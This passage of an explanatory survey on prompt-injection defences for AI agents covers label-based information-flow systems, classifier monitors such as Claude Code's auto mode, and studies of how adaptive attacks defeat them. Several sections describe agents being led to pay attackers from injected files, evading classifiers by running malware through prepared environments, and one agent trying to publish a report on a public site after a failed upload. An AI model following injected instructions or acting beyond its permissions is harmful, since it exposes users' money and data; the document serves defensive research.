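To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents in which every operation propagates labels. FIDES and CaMeL have a fixed division between a planner and an isolated model, but in LLMbda the programmer creates such divisions with commands that prompt the model, fork the conversation or clear it. Forking makes a temporary copy of the conversation for one step, then returns to the original. In one example, the program teaches the model a format for British postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses so that no address can affect how the model reads another.

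Forking a conversation and clearing the copy produces an isolated model. It can read a stranger's email without the email entering the main conversation, and its answer comes back labelled U.

The conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent to the model. If the model responds with program code, LLMbda runs that code under the conversation's label, so the guarantee can cover code that nobody has inspected. For example, code written after the model has read a stranger's email counts as untrusted, and tools that require trusted input will reject its output.

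*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a similar approach, using an existing security library for the programming language Haskell. Its isolated agents may also call tools, because the labels restrict which calls an agent can still make after it has read untrusted data.

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program satisfies the probabilistic, termination-insensitive form of noninterference described above. The proof makes no assumption about what the model writes. It compares the real system with an imaginary version that returns an empty value instead of running any computation whose label is too high for the observer to see. The imaginary version never uses hidden data, so its results have the same distribution whatever the secrets are. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, because a skipped computation cannot get stuck. Its distribution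 therefore serves as the ω that the definition of compatibility requires.

The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The LLMbda interpreter, which runs the agents and calls the model, is also written in Lean, and the theorems apply directly to that program. Many security proofs instead describe an idealised design and leave open whether the actual code matches it. Garby and colleagues believe the interpreter is the first running agent software with machine-checked security theorems.

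Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sends a meeting reminder using an email tool that accepts only a trusted subject and text, so an injection in the inbox can't change either. But the agent takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the tool doesn't check it. Noninterference still holds because the address keeps its U label, but the label has no effect unless a tool checks it. For preventing data theft, the recipient matters at least as much as the wording. Garby and colleagues say that a variant of the tool can restrict secret messages to approved recipients.

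The theorems also assume that all tools and data sources are part of the LLMbda program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since real agents exchange data with outside systems.

### Endorsement in the open

LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement, so a reviewer can find every place where a program marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues argue that in FIDES it can be hard to tell whether a value passed a check because of a deliberate exception or a leak.

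Suppose an isolated model sorts an email into one of four fixed categories, and the program endorses the category for use in a subject line. A stranger can influence which category the model picks, but this gives them at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence over the trusted part of the program. Endorsing an account number would give them far more influence, because there are many more possible account numbers.

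The endorsement command can remove U but never S. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected however a program uses endorsement and whatever an attacker puts into the untrusted inputs. Endorsement also has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so an email cannot become trusted even if its text leads the model to write the command. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the email by mistake. Garby and colleagues therefore describe an optional extra mark that prevents a program from endorsing the same data twice.

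The same mathematics would also support a declassification command, which would remove S but not U. The theorem would then guarantee integrity, but secrecy would depend on how the program used the command.

### Two successful attacks

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori practises its code on invented data and uses the real account only once it has a working plan. These practice runs replace the kind of retry loop that caused trouble in CaMeL, and a failed one has no real data to reveal. The test paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs in total, and two attacks succeeded.

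About two thirds of the pairs were easy to defend because the attack needed an action that the user's task did not involve, and Randori had written its plan before it saw the injection. In the other 47 pairs, the plan contained actions that could serve the attacker. These pairs account for 423 of the runs and both successful attacks, so the test of the labels was harder than the headline figure suggests. Even if no attacks had succeeded, 47 pairs would be too few to statistically rule out an attack success rate of up to about 8%.

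Both successful attacks involved the same task and the same model, GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent followed it and paid the attacker.

This is consistent with the theorems. The agent's plan endorsed the payment details in the file, and noninterference no longer protects the integrity of data that a program has endorsed. The theorem that still applies covers only secrecy, and sending money to the wrong account reveals no secret. If the file had contained a request for confidential records, the endorsement would have left the S on those records, and a tool that checked for S would not have sent them.

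Labels could have prevented the payment only by stopping the agent from using the file at all. The user had asked the agent to trust whatever the file contained, and the labels do not show whether a trusted file is genuine. Garby and colleagues report that the attack fails if the agent is not allowed to use endorsement, which follows from the rules because the payment tool would then reject an untrusted account number. Their test of this adds little, because it covered only the two models that had already resisted every attack with endorsement allowed. It is harder to settle who should decide on these exceptions, since in Randori the model writes them into its own plan.

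Garby and colleagues consider such cases the limit of what information-flow control can do. They say that four independent systems ran into the same remaining cases, but the systems' failures match less closely than that. CaMeL also failed on the payment task, which its developers placed outside their threat model. CaMeL, FIDES and another system, TACIT, share a case involving a quoted hotel review that AgentDojo scores as an attack.

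### Labels that last

A label is of little use if it disappears when the agent saves data for a later request. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent now gets the number from its own memory, so the number looks like internal data.

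SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, stores each result as a value, a label, and a description of what the value represents. When a new request arrives, the model that plans the task receives only the descriptions. It can plan to use an invoice without reading it, so instructions hidden in the invoice cannot affect the new plan. If the plan uses the invoice, SPA retrieves the value with its original label. An account number from an untrusted invoice therefore remains untrusted in later requests, and a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject it.

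In SPA, the model writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The planning language has only six kinds of step: retrieving stored data, calling a tool, consulting an isolated model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Because the language is limited, SPA can work out from the plan alone which data will influence each action. It allows data to flow to a destination only if the destination may receive data that secret and the data is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. It also checks both branches of every choice, and treats the answer shown to the user as a destination with its own policy. SPA blanks out any item in the answer that breaks this policy and shows the rest.

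A plan that breaks a tool's policy never runs, and SPA does not ask the model to revise it, which avoids the problem with CaMeL's retry loop. The check uses labels rather than the data itself, so a secret's value cannot affect whether a given plan passes. Girrens and Wang present and test this checking procedure, but they do not give a noninterference theorem like the one for LLMbda.

The memory test used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, rewritten as conversations of two to five requests in which later requests rely on earlier results. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them. Two of the successes with the checks on were in travel tasks where SPA had rejected the plan but AgentDojo still recorded a successful attack. On the original single-request tasks, the label checks reduced the rate from 0.4% to zero. All four attacks that succeeded without the checks targeted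 one banking task, in which the agent has to act on the contents of a file.

These results are weak evidence that the labels help, because almost no attacks succeeded without them. Writing the whole plan in advance had apparently stopped nearly all the attacks. The attacks were also a poor test of memory. When Girrens and Wang turned off the label checks and let the planning model read stored values directly, attacks still succeeded in only 0.6% of runs. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to lie dormant until a later request, and say future work needs attacks that are.

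The tests show that an agent can reuse data it has not read. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 90% of the cases where an earlier step had saved one. But the checks also reduced the share of multi-request tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because many ordinary tasks require acting on information from someone else.

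## How much protection do training, filters and approval prompts give?

Behavioural defences depend on a model or a person judging correctly. They interfere with ordinary work much less than label checks do, because the agent can still read a stranger's email and act on it. Vendors have worked extensively on these defences, and the best results improved sharply in 2026.

### Who does the judging

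Training relies on the agent's own model to recognise and ignore planted instructions. Developers fine-tune it on examples in which a document contains such an instruction and the correct response ignores it. One version, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page. Two methods from academic research, StruQ and SecAlign, specifically target injection. StruQ trains the model to follow instructions only in the part of its input that reserved markers set aside for them. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows an injection and one that ignores it, to prefer the second.

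Developers can also mark untrusted text before passing it to the model. Microsoft does this with spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction in the input comes from the user. Both add little overhead, but the marks don't guarantee a change in the model's behaviour, and in Lan and colleagues' experiment they often failed to change it.

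Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard are classifiers, like the filter that EchoLeak's email got past. The developer must choose how suspicious a text has to look before the software blocks it, and a stricter setting also blocks more harmless text.

A second model can instead compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request and judge whether the action is justified. This can catch the agent's own mistakes as well as injections. However, an injection can also manipulate the model that screens for it, as Narisetty and colleagues note, citing guidance from the security organisation OWASP.

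The last of these defences is human approval, one of the fallbacks in Meta's Rule of Two.

### Twelve defences that failed

Many of the defences published up to 2025 had attack success rates close to zero in their developers' tests, but most of those tests used fixed sets of injections written before the defence existed.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attack success rates were above 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching, above 90% against PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

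Narisetty and colleagues also cite work by Jia and others that found the same weakness in trained models. Adaptive attacks against StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark and in 80% to 100% of cases on another. Attacks against SecAlign succeeded somewhat less often, in 88% and 46% of cases. Both models also did worse at their legitimate tasks while under attack. A detector called Attention Tracker had separated injected from clean texts perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of the injections in a different collection. A trivial adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%.

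The original figures may well have been accurate for the attacks in the benchmarks, but people read them as evidence about attackers in general. The later figures measure attacks by skilled people who knew the defence and could keep revising their attempts, so they don't mean that nine out of ten hostile emails would get past a filter. Narisetty and colleagues accept that some of these defences stop most non-adaptive attacks and are useful as one layer among several.

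### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is the calculation behind the earlier figure of about 63% for 100 attempts against a filter that stops 99% of them.

Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, was among the models most resistant to prompt injection at the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Success rates against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. The table compares the Opus 4.5 results with the formula's predictions.

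| Attempts | Measured for Opus 4.5 | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt | Predicted from 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Opus 4.5 resisted 100 attempts much better than it would have if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success. This is probably because the test cases varied in difficulty, so the attacker succeeded quickly in some and failed all 100 attempts in others. The formula is therefore only a rough guide. It can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts. Even so, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded more than half the time against one of the best models available.

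The result also depends on what the agent is doing. Narisetty and colleagues say these figures come from coding environments, whereas The Decoder says only that they come from a Gray Swan benchmark. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding setting. When the model operated a graphical interface with additional safeguards on, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

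Such safeguards can considerably reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. Against the model alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, and improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. For three other Claude models, the rate fell from 12–14% to about 2%. These percentages count individual attacks, so the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts would be higher.

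Newer models do better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. However, the card warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

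According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. With a failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts at indirect injection would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures don't show how GPT-6 Sol ranks against the Claude models, because the companies used different tests.

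### No success in 720 attempts

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running most commands that could change something. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains how auto mode works and gives the evidence for it.

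Auto mode combines several behavioural defences. A detector scans web pages, files and tool results, and if it finds what looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to the model's context. A classifier then checks each tool call against what the user asked for and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. The classifier also receives facts that the command does not show, such as whether a code repository is public, because the same upload may be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

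Anthropic put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule works only when the classifier recognises an action as exfiltration. The classifier did recognise it in one case inside Anthropic, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The agents that leaked thousands of company screenshots made much the same mistake.

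Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test models' resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, which it did not show to Anthropic. In each, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times per model, making 720 attempts on each model.

| Agent and model | No added reviewer | Automatic reviewer on |
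|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the models had already resisted nearly every attempt without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that a reviewer can help, because successes fell from 137 to 42. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since updated its reviewer, which might change the result.

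The true attack success rate could also be above zero even if all 720 attempts failed. The usual upper bound is the rate at which 720 independent attempts would have a 5% chance of all failing. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

But the 720 attempts were not independent. Ten runs of one scenario use the same attack on the same task, so a model that resists the first run will probably resist the others. If all ten runs always agreed, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 4%. The correct upper limit is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how similar the repeated runs are.

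Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them after they failed against the newer models or auto mode. This made the comparison fairer, since every model faced unfamiliar attacks, but it also made the test a fixed benchmark, like those that had made the twelve defences look stronger than they were. Repeating the test cannot show how well auto mode would withstand an attacker who studies it and revises the attacks.

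Anthropic did arrange a more demanding test of the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

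Auto mode may do worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an outside test of an earlier version in 128 such scenarios, where auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were file changes that bypassed the classifier altogether. This is a failure of complete mediation, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it.

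### What people approve

Auto mode replaced a person's judgement, so Anthropic also measured how good that judgement was. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

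Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands (89.6%).

Testers grew less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Real users show signs of the same habit, approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

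The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. The commands were also openly dangerous, and a capable attacker's requests would be harder to catch because they would look like part of the job. The study is good evidence that constant approval requests give little protection, but the 13.6% figure may not carry over to other settings.

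Approval may work better when it is rare and the choice is meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot an attack in one, since users often reject a plan because they dislike it. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

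Auto mode also switches to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Human reviewers did much worse in the study, though a user who has just seen several blocked actions may be more alert than the testers were.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen the mode themselves, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

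### An attack the test did not contain

Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but was less convinced that it protects against prompt injection. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team had joked that the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta", and Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that claim. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong". He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions make the agent install a second, malicious package.

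Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode with Opus 5. The agent ran harmless-looking code in an environment that the attacker had prepared, and the environment made that code run malware (Willison, 2026). In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main form of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second form worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the question was whether auto mode could fail against a determined researcher, and one success was enough to show that it could.

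Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a stranger's instructions. Rehberger's result therefore does not contradict the zero injection rate in Trajectory Labs' test, but it shows that the same harm can be easy to cause even when injections very rarely succeed. As with malicious skills, the damage came from code whose effects were not visible in the command the classifier checked.

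### Is 99% a failing grade?

The Economist made its comparison with Victorian bridges while arguing that AI engineers should accept that models will sometimes fail, and build in enough redundancy to survive it. In the passage that Willison quotes, the magazine criticises AI companies because their engineers treat a vulnerability as conventional programmers do, as an error that goes away once someone fixes it. It complains that they act as if more training data and better system prompts could solve the problem.

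Willison mostly agrees with this as a description of how to build software on LLMs, and objects only to applying it to security. The magazine mentions that some of the Victorians' bad iron came from dishonest suppliers, but the suppliers presumably wanted to save money, not to bring the bridge down.

Adding layers multiplies protection only if they fail independently. Suppose an injection misleads the model in 0.09% of attempts, and the classifier misses 11% of the harmful actions that follow. If these failures were independent, about one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both layers at once, such as a story that misleads the model and also gets the classifier to accept the action as justified. Rehberger's attack got past both layers because the command looked ordinary. EchoLeak also bypassed each of Copilot's protections in turn.

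The Economist's approach suits accidents much better than attacks. An agent that publishes a report in the wrong place is not searching for a gap in the classifier, so a check that stops 89% of such mistakes should prevent most of the harm. Willison worries more about injection than about accidental damage. A tolerable failure rate for attacks would have to reflect how many attempts the attacker can make and how much harm one success would do. Someone who sends hostile emails can make thousands of attempts for almost nothing, and nobody can recall data once it has leaked.

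Limiting the damage a single failure can do is also a form of redundancy, and Willison and the engineers agree on this more than their argument suggests. Rehberger advises people to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison endorses the sandbox, and the auto mode results had already made him want to find productive ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

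## Can a guarantee by construction be told apart from good behaviour?

A coding agent that runs in auto mode inside a sandbox has two different kinds of protection. Auto mode relies on a classifier to recognise dangerous commands, while the sandbox blocks forbidden network connections however harmless the command looks. In Microsoft's terms, the classifier is a probabilistic defence and the sandbox is a deterministic one.

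### Microsoft's dividing line

A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model. Microsoft counts its system prompts, spotlighting and the Prompt Shields classifier as probabilistic. Its deterministic defences include permissions that limit which files Copilot can use, and blocks on known ways of getting data out, such as images and certain untrusted links. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but considers deterministic detection of injections an unsolved problem. It therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm.

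*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sorts published research under the same two headings. It describes the deterministic systems as sharing the idea that the agent should not make decisions based on untrusted data.

The words "deterministic" and "probabilistic" can mislead. A classifier that always gives the same answer for the same text is deterministic, but an attacker who finds a text that fools it can keep reusing that text. Encryption is probabilistic because an attacker might guess the key, but designers can calculate the odds in advance and make them negligible. A more useful test is whether a protection depends on a model or a person correctly judging what a text means.

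A deterministic defence also covers only a particular attack. Microsoft used software to enforce its rules about images in Copilot's answers, but EchoLeak and ReLeak both got around them.

Whole systems are also hard to classify. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* lists RTBAS among the deterministic defences, although RTBAS can use a model as a judge to decide which labels to carry forward. If the judge wrongly drops a "secret" label, the next check will apply its rule correctly and still let the secret out.

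### Can an attacker forge a learned boundary?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training and architecture differ in kind, and support this with two theorems. The first concerns an agent that receives trusted instructions and untrusted content in one stream of tokens, and decides which parts are commands using only those tokens and the model's own computation. They conclude that, however the model learns to separate the two under these conditions, an attacker can use some text to make it treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The same applies to a second model that screens the stream.

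The argument that an attacker can forge a text's status is only a sketch of a proof. If a system infers that status from the text's content, the attacker controls the evidence and can imitate the markers, tone or any other feature the model has learned to rely on. This makes forgery plausible, but it doesn't show that imitation must succeed against every possible model. A filter that had learned to treat all text as data would be a counterexample, though it would be useless because it would also ignore its user's instructions. A full proof would need a further condition, such as that the agent still obeys its user.

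If an attacker can reproduce, token for token, a stream in which the model obeys its user, the model must respond in the same way, because it has no other information. Developers can prevent exact copies by reserving certain markers and stripping them from untrusted text. The markers then reliably show where each part of the stream came from, but the model's habit of acting on them is still learned rather than guaranteed. StruQ uses reserved markers, and adaptive attacks still defeated it.

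"Non-zero probability" is also a weak conclusion. A model that chooses its words at random usually gives every possible continuation at least a tiny chance, so it could write a forbidden tool call even with no attacker present. A chance of one in a trillion would satisfy the theorem, and most engineers would accept that risk. The theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find text that triggers the call, or how often that text works. That evidence comes from experiments, such as the adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that training can reduce attacks and that many deployments may never be compromised. They claim only that training alone cannot give a deterministic guarantee.

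*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a related result that depends on a measurable quantity. It considers how a model internally represents trusted instructions and untrusted content, and asks how often the best possible guesser would mistake one for the other. The answer depends on the total variation distance, *TV*, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When both kinds of text are equally common, the standard formula for the guesser's error rate is

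(1 − *TV*) / 2.

At a distance of 0.98, the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. The error disappears only if the representations never overlap, so the result would not apply to a training method that kept them completely apart. The formula also gives an average error, while an attacker will look for the texts that are hardest to classify.

Bhattarai and Vu dispute the view that better-aligned models will eventually solve the problem. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model cannot verify where a text came from, because its input contains no proof of origin. A helpful model will therefore follow a helpful-sounding instruction from the wrong person. This argument is better than the theorem because it explains why alignment is not enough. A capable model can often guess the source from context, which may be why recent models resist so many injections, but it cannot verify the guess.

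### A gate outside the model

The second theorem concerns the gate in Bhattarai and Vu's Trinity design. A policy function, σ, takes a proposed action, its parameters and some context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data, and returns "allow" or "deny". The theorem requires σ to be deterministic, to contain no language model, to work as specified and to check every action. Under those conditions, no sequence of model outputs can make the system carry out an action that is missing from its finite list, or one for which

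σ(action, parameters, context) = deny.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions. If every action has to pass the gate, an action the gate refuses doesn't happen. The theorem is still useful because it covers every sequence of outputs, including any number of attempts at a denied action, so nobody has to estimate how persuasive the attacker is or how well the model resists.

The conditions for a formal guarantee are much harder to meet than to state. A gate can work as specified while enforcing a bad policy. If the policy lets an agent email any customer, a prompt injection could make the agent send one customer's file to another without violating the formal guarantee.

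Bhattarai and Vu take this objection more seriously than any other, and concede that deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe is related to problems no program can solve. They answer that the gate only has to enforce rules written by people, which should be cautious and have explicit exceptions. This is reasonable, but it means the theorem guarantees only obedience to the policy, and someone else has to show that the policy protects the data.

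The gate must also be the agent's only way to act. The guarantees of *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, depend on three adapters being the only paths to models, tools and storage. The paper warns that agents in real companies may already hold credentials or have direct access to files. Copilot's sandbox had a gap of this kind in ReLeak.

Guarantees by construction can therefore fail too, though usually in a different way. A classifier may fail on some inputs even when everything works as its designers expected, whereas a gate fails only when one of its assumptions is false. An attacker who discovers the false assumption may be able to exfiltrate data every time until someone fixes the gap, so a gate with a hidden gap can be less safe than a good classifier. The gate's advantage is that engineers can write down its assumptions and check them one by one.

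### Two defences with the same score

If two defences both stop every attack in a test, the score alone cannot show which has a guarantee. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) proposes classifying defences by the source of their assurance, and predicts that each defence will fail in the way that source fails.

| Level | Source of assurance | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own declaration that something is safe | The attacker persuades the model |
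| L1 | Fixed rules, such as keyword lists | The attacker rewords the request |
| L2 | Recorded facts, such as a log entry showing that the user confirmed an action | Someone forges the record, or the harm lies in something nobody checked |
| L3, L4 | Systems in which software can decide whether a property holds, for one property (L3) or a whole domain (L4) | The harm falls outside the property or domain |
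| L5 | Proof of safety against everything | Yin considers this level impossible |

Yin applied the scheme to 22 security defences and placed FIDES and CaMeL at L3. The defences at that level control where data can flow or what a program can access. None of them decides whether an action is dangerous in general, because no program can do so without a precise definition of danger.

The levels do not sort defences neatly. L1 groups lists of permitted tools with keyword filters, although rewording a request can get past a filter but cannot add a tool to the list. Llama Guard, a trained classifier, is above both at L2. Yin says that the scheme does not rank defences, and these placements are a good reason not to use it that way. The raters were language models from one family, and two of them agreed on 20 of the 22 defences. Yin takes this agreement as evidence that the procedure is repeatable,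 not that the categories are right.

To compare two kinds of assurance, Yin built a small agent on DeepSeek-chat that stored outside content in its memory and could make transfers, send emails, delete files and post comments. Yin tested each defence on 30 malicious and 20 benign scenarios. Each malicious scenario ran with 12 attack variants, eight written by Yin and four taken from AgentDojo, which together with the benign scenarios gave 380 cases per defence. An attack counted as successful only if a high-risk tool ran with complete arguments and changed the system's state.

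Yin tested four defences:

- A **hardened prompt** told the model to ignore instructions in outside content and never to take a high-risk action without an explicit request from the user.
- A **keyword filter** looked for terms such as "transfer" and "delete".
- A **confirmation gate** allowed high-risk tools only if the platform had recorded a confirmation, and ignored any text claiming that the user had confirmed.
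- A **schema sandbox** checked the arguments of each call against permitted types, ranges and recipients.

The "compliance" column shows how often the model proposed the high-risk action, even with empty arguments, whether or not the action then ran.

| Defence | Attack success | Compliance | Benign success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 0% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 49.2% | 100% |
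| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Schema sandbox | 6.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
| Prompt and filter together | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Gate and sandbox together | 0% | 49.7% | 100% |

Each combination stopped all 360 attacks, so the two results are equally strong statistical evidence. Each is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.8% if the attempts were independent, or nearly 10% if only the 30 scenarios were. Auto mode's result of no successful attacks in 720 attempts had the same weakness.

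No harmful action was executed under either defence, but the model's compliance with the attacker shows that the reasons differed. With the gate and sandbox, the attacker influenced the model in about half the cases. The model proposed the harmful action with all its details, and the gate blocked it because no confirmation was on record. With the prompt and filter, the model proposed the action about a quarter of the time but mostly left out the arguments, so there was nothing to execute. Yin calls this hedging. The gate and sandbox would still prevent the action if the model were easier to influence, but the result for the prompt and filter depends on this model continuing to hedge.

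A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern. It proposed the harmful action in 31.7% of cases with the gate and sandbox, and in 1.4% with the prompt and filter. No attack succeeded against either combination.

### How strong is Yin's evidence?

Yin predicts that a strong enough attack would break the hardened prompt, but none of the attacks tested did. The prompt held for seven rounds in which the attacker revised each failed attempt, and it also held against attacks Yin designed to make the model supply complete arguments. The keyword filter's failure rate rose to 83.3% over seven rounds. In this testbed, the argument that the prompt's zero failure rate is fragile therefore rests on how the defence works, not on an observed failure.

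The prompt also prevented the agent from completing any of the 20 benign tasks. An agent that is switched off would get the same two scores, so the result is weak evidence about prompts that leave an agent able to work.

The confirmation gate's test was easier than real use would be. Judging by its scores, confirmations existed for the benign actions but not for the malicious ones. In practice, users would have to create those records by approving requests, and in Anthropic's study most testers approved an openly dangerous command. Yin also cites results for a similar gate, PPMF, which stopped every attack when its records were intact but let 8.8% succeed when attackers had forged a tenth of the confirmations.

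Yin placed the schema sandbox at L3, but it leaked from the start, and its failure rate had reached 30% after seven rounds. The attacks used arguments that the schema allowed. Every call still fit the schema, as the design guaranteed, but that guarantee did not rule out harm. It is therefore not very informative to call a defence structural without stating which property the structure enforces.

Yin also ran the defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacked runs for each.

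| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Yin's prompt-based stack | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Yin's gate and sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Spotlighting | 3.1% | 88.0% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 0% | 25.0% |

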